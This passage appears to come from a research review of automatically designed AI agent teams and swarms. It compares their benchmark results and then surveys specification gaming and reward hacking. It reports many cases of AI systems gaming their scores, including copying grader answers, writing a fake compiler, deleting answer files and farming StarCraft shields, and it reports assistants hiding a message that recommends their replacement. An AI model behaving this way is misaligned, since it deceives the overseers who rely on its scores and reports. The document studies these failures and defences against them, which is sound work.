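Cadet and colleagues used software to look for features that predicted a higher score, then checked the most promising ones on searches the software had not seen. They limited this check to 13 kinds of puzzle on which a workflow's design predicted its score reasonably well.

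| Feature of the workflow | Typical difference in puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Starts with a star | −4.5 percentage points |
| Uses shared memory | +13.5 percentage points |
| Has longer prompts than most | +11.8 percentage points |

These differences are correlations. AFlow builds on its best workflows, so a feature that happened to be in a good early workflow would appear in many good later ones. Workflows with shared memory also cost nearly twice as much as those with a debate, and some of their advantage may come from the extra text. Longer prompts may do better because they contain more of the information an agent needs, and Cadet and colleagues do not claim that length itself helps.

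Differences in experimental setup may explain why stars did poorly while self-consistency, which also combines independent answers, did well. Cadet and colleagues ran the workers at temperature zero, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. Self-consistency depends on answers varying, so that the vote can outweigh occasional mistakes. Cadet and colleagues also compared stars with other workflows rather than with a single answer.

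Cadet and colleagues do report a comparison with single calls, and at first sight it is very good news for teams. On puzzles that involve following directions in ordinary language, one call to the full GPT-5.4 solved 10%, while workflows of smaller models solved 89% on average. But in another table, which covers all the workflows, the average for the same puzzles is 56%. The two tables disagree throughout, and the overall conclusion depends on which one is used:

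| Average over 26 kinds of puzzle | Share solved |
|---|---|
| One call to GPT-5.4 | 24% |
| One call to GPT-5.4-mini | 15% |
| One call to GPT-5.4-nano | 7% |
| Workflows, according to the comparison with single calls | 35% |
| Workflows, according to the table of all workflows | 17% |

The average workflow beats one call to GPT-5.4 on 19 of the 26 kinds of puzzle by the higher figures, but on only nine by the lower ones, including two where the margin is less than a tenth of a percentage point. Cadet and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. The higher figures might be averages over the best workflow from each search. The lower figures match the average given elsewhere in the paper for the whole collection, so they are the safer estimate of a typical workflow's performance.

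A workflow could make 20 model calls, while the single model had one. The comparison had no baseline that took a vote among 20 of the single model's answers, so it can't separate the benefit of organisation from the benefit of more attempts. The best workflows scored far higher, including 100% on eight kinds of puzzle, but they were the best of roughly a thousand, each tested on only 20 puzzles. If a thousand workflows each had an 80% chance of solving each puzzle, about 12 would get all 20 right by chance.

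### When coordination helps

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared fixed arrangements of agents, without any search. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for a total of 260 combinations. In an independent team, the agents work separately and don't receive each other's output. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work, the agents in a decentralised team debate with each other, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and debate. All five arrangements had the same tools and similar computing budgets.

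The table shows changes in success rate as a percentage of the single agent's rate, so a rise from 34.9% to 63.1% counts as a gain of 80.8%.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
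| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. Financial analysis benefited because three agents could study regulation, company filings and operations at the same time. Crafting an object is a short sequence of looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. In one example, one agent handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting, although only the crafting job was necessary. The agents used their budget to exchange information that a single agent would already have had.

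Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents is no longer worthwhile once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. This rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on the software and command-line tasks, but it is only a rough guide. The effect behind it, that extra agents help less when one agent already does well, is not statistically significant once the analysis accounts for there being only six benchmarks. The expert's financial team is also an exception. It scored 96.5%, even though a single GPT-5 answer was right 48.5% of the time, which is above the 45% threshold.

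A formula based on all the measurements picked the best arrangement for 87% of the combinations that Kim and colleagues had held back, compared with 20% for a random choice. But those combinations came from the same six benchmarks, and the formula is much less reliable at predicting success rates on other benchmarks, which is what a developer with a new task would need.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' text, of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not failure rates. Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks overall, independent teams on 63.0% and centralised teams on 53.7%. An independent team is therefore about 1.2 times as likely to fail as a single agent, and a centralised team is about equally likely.

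Checking seems to help with some kinds of mistake, since more communication gives agents more chances to correct each other. Agents contradicted themselves in 16.8% of cases in independent teams but in 9.1% under an orchestrator. However, more communication also gives agents more to get wrong. Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents occurred in 12.4% of cases in hybrid teams, compared with 1.8% in centralised teams.

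### Equal budgets for thinking

A team that makes ten model calls can do more reasoning than an agent that makes one. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares the two under the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning before it answers. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, for example, each worker in a team of four gets 250. The questions required finding several facts in sequence, such as a person's birthplace and then the founder of the university there.

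With 1,000 tokens, a single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, while debate, the best of five kinds of team, answered 38.8%. The gap narrowed as the budget grew, and with 10,000 tokens the single agent scored 42.6% and the best team 42.3%. Teams were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which was too few for either to reason usefully. Debate also did better than the single agent in some cases, such as with Gemini-2.5-Pro on the harder of the two question sets.

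Single agents often used far fewer thinking tokens than the limit allowed. On the harder questions, with Gemini-2.5-Flash and a limit of 1,000, they typically wrote fewer than 300 thinking tokens and did slightly better than a team working in sequence, which wrote about 500.

Tran and Kiela support the result with a theorem from information theory, the data processing inequality. If an agent reads some material and writes a message about it, the message can't contain more information about the right answer than the material did, and may contain less. A single agent that made perfect use of everything it read could therefore do at least as well as one that saw only the message. But the theorem doesn't account for the difficulty of reasoning from the information. People make mistakes when solving a Sudoku, for example, even though the grid contains all the information they need.

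The argument also depends on models using the material perfectly, which real models do not do. Tran and Kiela tested this by damaging the agents' text. The single agent stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences, but the team that worked in sequence did better when they replaced 70% of the text with random words. This fits the success of the expert's financial team, in which each calculating agent received a short extract instead of pages of share prices. Dividing a job may help most when it keeps confusing material away from the agent doing the reasoning.

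### What a benchmark score assures

A good score is evidence about the average result on problems like those in the test. The expert-designed financial team answered 96.5% of 588 problems correctly, so its true failure rate on further problems from the same generator is probably between 2% and 5%. A bank that ran a thousand such problems a day should expect about 35 wrong answers a day, and the score doesn't measure how much each would cost.

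The average can also hide differences that matter to a user. In one of Tran and Kiela's comparisons, there were 124 questions that only the single agent got right and 72 that only the team got right. Someone whose work resembled those 72 questions would be better off with the team, despite its lower average. A high score may also come from a loophole in the test, and automated search is good at finding loopholes.

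Automatically designed teams also have no guaranteed minimum performance on new problems. With Gemini-2.5-Pro, the workflow AFlow chose solved none of the 168 software problems in Jwalapuram and colleagues' test, while the same model solved 28.7% with one answer per problem. By contrast, a proof about a message protocol rules out certain failures if the agents follow the protocol, but TraceFix's agents did not always follow it.

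Even a perfect score on all 588 financial problems would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of one in 200. To show with the same confidence that a team fails less than once in a million problems, testers would have to run it on about three million problems without an error, all drawn from the same mix it will face in use.

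## How often the outcome is not the one intended

Solving three million test problems without an error would be poor evidence that a design produces the intended outcome if the test rewarded the wrong thing. A design can go wrong in four ways, and each needs a different check.

The search may meet the objective in a way nobody wanted, which is called specification gaming. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives an example involving GenProg, which uses evolution to repair faulty programs and scores each candidate by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which satisfied the tests because it contained nothing out of order.

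A design may also miss its objective outside the conditions used in the search, as the neural-network controllers did when they were moved from simulation to real e-pucks. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a neural network that simulated the video game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting, but these do not work in the real game.

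The search may settle on something trivial. Half of the AFlow workflows that Jwalapuram and colleagues examined had ended up asking one question three times and taking a vote. Dharna and colleagues recount a more extreme case, in which a team at OpenAI trained a language model to write text that another program would rate as positive, and the model steered every story towards a wedding party.

A design can meet its objective and still cause damage. Researchers trained a controller to hold the hot plasma in a fusion reactor steady with magnetic coils. It succeeded, but it used coils meant for another purpose, which put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the physicists running the reactor asked the team never to use the controller again.

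| What goes wrong | Score in use | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective met in an unwanted way | High | Watching the result, or scoring it differently |
| Objective missed in use | Low | A trial under real conditions |
| Trivial design | Same as a much simpler design's | A comparison with that simpler design |
| Harmful side effects | High | Measuring what the score leaves out |

The cases overlap, since an empty list is both trivial and unwanted. But a falling score will reveal the problem only when a design misses its objective in use.

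### When a score is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a score that can mislead a search. They distinguish the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the proxy, which the search maximises. Let J₁ and J₂ be the average totals that a controller earns under the two. The pair is hackable if the available controllers include two, π and π′, for which

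J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and the true reward rank these two controllers in opposite orders, so a search could raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

The gathering task has this problem if the designer wants all 20 robots on spot A but scores them by the share in the largest cluster. Gathering on spot B then scores higher than an even split between the two spots, even though the split is closer to the target.

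Small changes to a proxy reward can decide whether it is hackable. Skalse and colleagues use the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no set of cleaned rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but earns fewer true points.

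Whether a proxy is safe also depends on which controllers are available. The safe proxy, which counts the attic and the bedroom, can rank a worse plan higher if the robot may decide at random whether to clean a room. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, averages 0.6 on both the proxy and the true objective. Cleaning the attic half the time and the kitchen every time averages 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true objective.

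Skalse and colleagues proved that, if every random mixture of actions is available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all controllers exactly as the true reward does, or if either the proxy or the true reward gives every controller the same score. With a finite list of controllers, such as the 194,481 that Gauci and colleagues tried, there is always some unhackable proxy outside these two cases. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding a mild condition on how much the controllers' behaviour varies. The designer still has to find such a proxy, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that the first plausible formula will be one.

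Removing controllers from the list can remove reversals but never add them. This is a reason to use modular design even apart from the reality gap, because a search limited to combining a dozen sensible behaviours has fewer ways to exploit a flawed score.

This definition is very strict. A proxy and a true reward count as a hackable pair if they rank just two controllers in opposite orders, even if both controllers are so poor that no search would choose either. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also uses. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference controller, and counts such a proxy as hackable if the controller that maximises it does worse than the reference by the true reward. If the reference is an expert's hand-written controller,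 a user can apply this definition to judge whether searching with the proxy could leave the group worse off than hand design would.

### Cases with several agents

Most of the evidence that real searches exploit such reversals comes from collections of anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers in digital evolution for their stories and chose 32 accounts from 90 submissions. Dharna and colleagues' 2026 sequel covers machine learning more broadly. Sixteen of its 26 accounts are newly documented and told by the scientists who were there.

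One of the multi-agent cases comes from a training environment based on the strategy game StarCraft II, in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of an army. The designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields, but some enemies' shields grow back. The agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for the shields to recover and damage them again, which earned more reward than winning the battle.

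In other experiments with the same environment, the designers left out the extra rewards for damage. The agents' results improved steadily, and training seemed to be going well until the researchers watched a battle. The units had left the area in which the learning agents controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in program, which was good at fighting, had taken over. To stop this, the team changed the boundary, though they could have rewritten the reward instead.

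A training method called PAIRED produced something like collusion. One program creates practice tasks for two others and is rewarded with the difference between their scores, which should lead it to create tasks that one of them can do and the other still has to learn. In a robotics version, the task-creating program could change the forces on the robot's joints during a trial. It apparently detected which of the two programs was attempting the task, and made the task easy for one and nearly impossible for the other. The difference in scores was large, but the training did not work. The researchers never fully established how the program told the two apart.

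Lehman and colleagues also describe groups of small wheeled robots that Sara Mitri and others evolved to find food and avoid poison. The robots could switch on a blue light. Once some had evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, competing robots evolved to light up beside the poison. In other experiments that favoured competition, robots still lit up when they found food, but then drove behind it, where the others could not see the light. Where conditions favoured altruism, the robots evolved to show each other the food.

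Documented cases in swarms with a shared task are harder to find. The closest come from two of the robot experiments. Cedrata's robots crept slowly enough to count as stopped, and Salman and colleagues' evolved robots halted when the signal usually came instead of responding to it. Swarm researchers do expect such problems. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) warns that evolution may maximise a loosely written score in unwanted ways, and *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) notes that a suitable score becomes harder to write as the task grows more complex. Both warnings are general, and neither paper gives a frequency.

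The collections don't show how often outcomes differ from those intended either. Nobody knows how many experiments the 90 submissions came from, so they could represent 9% of 1,000 experiments or 0.09% of 100,000. The editors also picked the most striking stories, and many researchers must have fixed dull loopholes without telling anyone. Lehman and colleagues believe that surprises in evolution probably come most often from a mismatch between what people intended to select and what they actually selected. This is an informed opinion about the causes of surprises, and it doesn't establish how often a search produces one.

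Skalse and colleagues cite one early study that gives a rate of reward hacking. Alexander Pan and others wrote imperfect rewards for several environments, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. They wrote the rewards to study hacking, so this rate doesn't estimate how often it happens when a designer is trying to avoid it.

### What the measured rates count

Several research groups have since fixed a set of tasks in advance and counted what language-model agents do on every run. They count quite different things, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

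*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on jobs such as extracting records from a large log file, in environments that contained shortcuts. Its exploit rate is the share of runs in which the run's log shows at least one exploit, even if the final answer was correct. In one run, OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two steps, whereas doing the task honestly takes about eight.

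Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and initial training as R1-Zero, had a rate of 0.6%. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero further by reinforcement learning and V3 mainly on worked examples. The gap between their rates is too large to be due to chance, but it cannot show how much of the difference reinforcement learning caused, because the rest of their later training differed as well.

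Exploits were more common when tasks were harder to complete honestly. On harder versions of the same tasks, R1-Zero's exploit rate rose to 22.3%, and the two Claude models that had previously shown no exploits reached 1.8% and 1.2%. Rates also jumped when a job had five dependent steps, the fifth being the first whose result the agent could not check itself. Long workflows for teams have a similar structure, though Thaman tested only single agents.

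*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compares four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, developers had made the second model from the first by training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. In all four pairs, the second model gamed its instructions more often. The relative increases ranged from 32% to 170%, which would raise a rate of 10% to between 13% and 27%. The increase was much larger on coding tasks than on others. Some of the increase may reflect greater ability, because the earlier models sometimes did not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to have anything to exploit.

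Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quarterly quota only by recording a sale that does not qualify. In another, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing it. Every frontier model they tested misbehaved at least some of the time in most of the eight. These rates therefore apply when a loophole is available and honest work may not earn a high score. Ordinary jobs will offer such choices less often, but nobody has measured how much less.

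In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a common data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined the same features as a real user would. For instance, an agent building a database could check joining tables and grouping results separately, but the hidden tests required both in one query. The study measured the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed, rather than counting exploits.

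Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. The gap tended to widen with the size of the program. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, though code size accounted for only a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. Some of it clearly was, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But an honest programmer who builds each part well and connects them badly would also show a gap. The gap is therefore a poor measure of how often agents cheat, though a good one of how far visible tests overstate quality.

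The highest figures come from *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to examine 2,385 records of agents' work on 15 benchmarks. This turned up evidence of loopholes and reward hacking in 67.0% of the records from Frontier Science and on 66.7% of the tasks in AutoLab. These are only two of the benchmarks, so two-thirds is not a general rate. The definition is also broad enough to include a case in which the agent broke no rule. The AutoLab task was to produce an efficient procedure for sorting numbers, and the agent submitted a published solution already known to be the best possible. Shao and colleagues count this because the score suggests that the agent had discovered something, which is a fault in the test more than in the agent.

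Evidence from people who run such searches in their work is less precise but closer to automatic design. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, uses language models to evolve programs that maximise a score the user writes. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments with it over three months. In earlier trials, some evolved programs had raised their scores through reward hacks, such as returning the wrong type of data, so the developers added an agent that checks each experiment for known loopholes before it starts. Even so, Bäuerle and colleagues describe diagnosing reward hacks as part of the experts' regular work, along with setting goals and interpreting results. The mathematicians often realised what they had meant to ask for only after seeing what the system did with their first attempt.

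Most of these figures concern single agents, and none is a rate for robot swarms or for teams designed from a collective goal. The studies also do not measure how often hand-designed groups do something their designers did not intend, so they cannot show that automatic design produces unintended outcomes more often.

### Why a longer search is riskier

Exploits can be rare among candidates but common among winners, because a search keeps whichever candidate scores highest. Suppose 0.5% of candidates exploit the score and every exploit outranks every other design. The search then selects an exploit whenever it has tried at least one. For n candidates, the chance of this is 1 − 0.995ⁿ.

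| Candidates tried | Chance of selecting an exploit if 0.5% are exploits | Chance if 0.05% are exploits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 39% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 39% |

AFlow usually runs for 20 rounds. EvoStick breeds about 16,000 new networks for each task, so it would probably produce an exploit even if only one candidate in 10,000 were one.

The calculation assumes that candidates are independent, so that one being an exploit does not change the chance that the next one is. This is false in evolution, because most candidates are altered copies of earlier ones. A thousand similar candidates may all miss a loophole, so the true risk can be lower than in the table until one of them finds it. That candidate then scores well and gets copied, which spreads the exploit. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment in which one evolved program deleted the files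 containing the correct answers. The scoring program then gave full marks to that program and all its competitors.

Exploits are also selected because they outscore honest designs. If an exploit scored only high enough to reach the top tenth, about 100 honest candidates in a search of 1,000 would beat it, and a longer search would make it less likely to win. The danger is greatest where honest scores have a ceiling and the exploit's score does not. In StarCraft, for example, agents can destroy an enemy only once but can damage its regenerating shield repeatedly.

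Experiments give some support to the idea that more search means more risk. Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap between results on visible and hidden tests at each step of the search. The gap never disappeared, and the worst cases often got worse as the search went on. Dharna and colleagues report that a better method of exploring the game NetHack found a loophole that earlier methods had missed. The task was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a hallucinogenic monster, which made other monsters change appearance at random until one looked like the Oracle. The scoring program counted this as reaching the Oracle. It recorded 40% of runs as successes, and the researchers at first thought they had a breakthrough.

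### Testing the winner on something new

The most obvious remedy is held-out scoring, which means judging the result by tests that the search never used. This exposes a design that has memorised the visible tests, and it is how SpecBench exposed the fake compiler. It does not help if the held-out tests have the same flaw as the visible ones. StarCraft agents that farm shields would also score highly on maps they had never seen, because shields grow back there too. The held-out score has to measure the goal differently, for example by counting battles won.

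A long search can still select an exploit when the check is good. Suppose designers apply a held-out test to all candidates and choose the best of those that pass. If the test catches nine exploits in ten and passes every honest design, the share of exploits falls from 0.5% to 0.05%. According to the table, a search through 1,000 candidates would still select an exploit 39% of the time.

Testing only the winner, and repeating the whole search if it fails, is much worse. About 99.3% of the winners are exploits, and a tenth of these pass, while only 0.7% of the winners are honest. Exploits therefore make up 94% of the designs that eventually pass. After a failed test, the designers should repair the score or the simulator, because running the search again unchanged gives the remaining exploits another chance to pass. The odds may be worse in practice, since the exploits that a test misses tend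 to be of the same kind, and repeated searches against the same test will favour that kind.

### Removing the opportunity

Designers can also block exploits instead of detecting them. When Thaman hid the grader's files, checked each step and protected the scoring code, the share of runs with exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many tasks as before (82.8%, compared with 83.2%). Instructions are less effective than these protections. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that telling models not to exploit the task, or letting them report that they could not do it, reduced gaming substantially but did not end it.

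This matters for workflow search because its objective is often a public benchmark, and many public benchmarks are easy to exploit. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built a tool that looks for loopholes in benchmarks. It found working exploits in all ten they examined and got nearly perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. For SWE-bench, which consists of real software bugs, a nine-line file made every test report success.

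Wang and colleagues then had the tool alternate between finding loopholes and closing them. On four benchmarks, the share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two of them it could exploit no tasks after at most three rounds. However, they chose benchmarks whose basic design was sound, and a stronger search might find loopholes that this tool missed.

Fixing loopholes one at a time can take a while. Dharna and colleagues describe teams of agents that learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground. The playground had no edge at first, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it indefinitely, so the researchers added boundaries. Later the seekers learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to force the seekers' ramps out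 through the corner of the outer wall.

A constraint works best when designers know exactly what must not happen. The fusion team stopped the controller from using the unsuitable coils and trained it again, and the new controller held the plasma steady without straining the machine. The collision filter that Chen and colleagues used for their robots follows the same principle. It blocks unsafe moves, so safety does not have to be traded off against the score. But somebody has to think of the constraint. Before the first experiment, nobody had specified that the fusion controller should avoid straining the machine, because any engineer would have known this without being told.

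### Looking at what the search produced

Human review can catch problems that nobody thought to write down. In many of the collected cases, the score looked excellent and people noticed the problem only when they watched a video or read the program. Sometimes the reviewer has to be an expert. One evolutionary search produced underground rock layouts that closely fitted the echoes from controlled explosions, but a specialist immediately rejected them as geologically absurd.

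Designers cannot review every candidate in a large search. AlphaEvolve, for example, can generate tens of thousands of programs, often thousands of lines long. But designers have to understand only the candidate they intend to use, and modular methods make that easier. A person can read a state machine with four states and ask why the robots leave the black spot, but can learn very little from the 50 weights of an EvoStick network. With a network, the reviewer has to rely on watching the robots, and may not see what they do in rare situations.

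Reviewers can also be fooled, especially when their approval determines the score. Researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people to judge short videos. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Adding visual cues that showed depth solved the problem.

Reviewers can also check the written reasoning that language models often leave. In Thaman's test, the models that showed their reasoning explicitly justified 72% of their exploits. They usually presented the shortcut as a sensible way to save time, so a reviewer looking only for signs of bad intent could miss it. They gave no explanation for the other 28%, which a reviewer could find only by checking what the agent had done.
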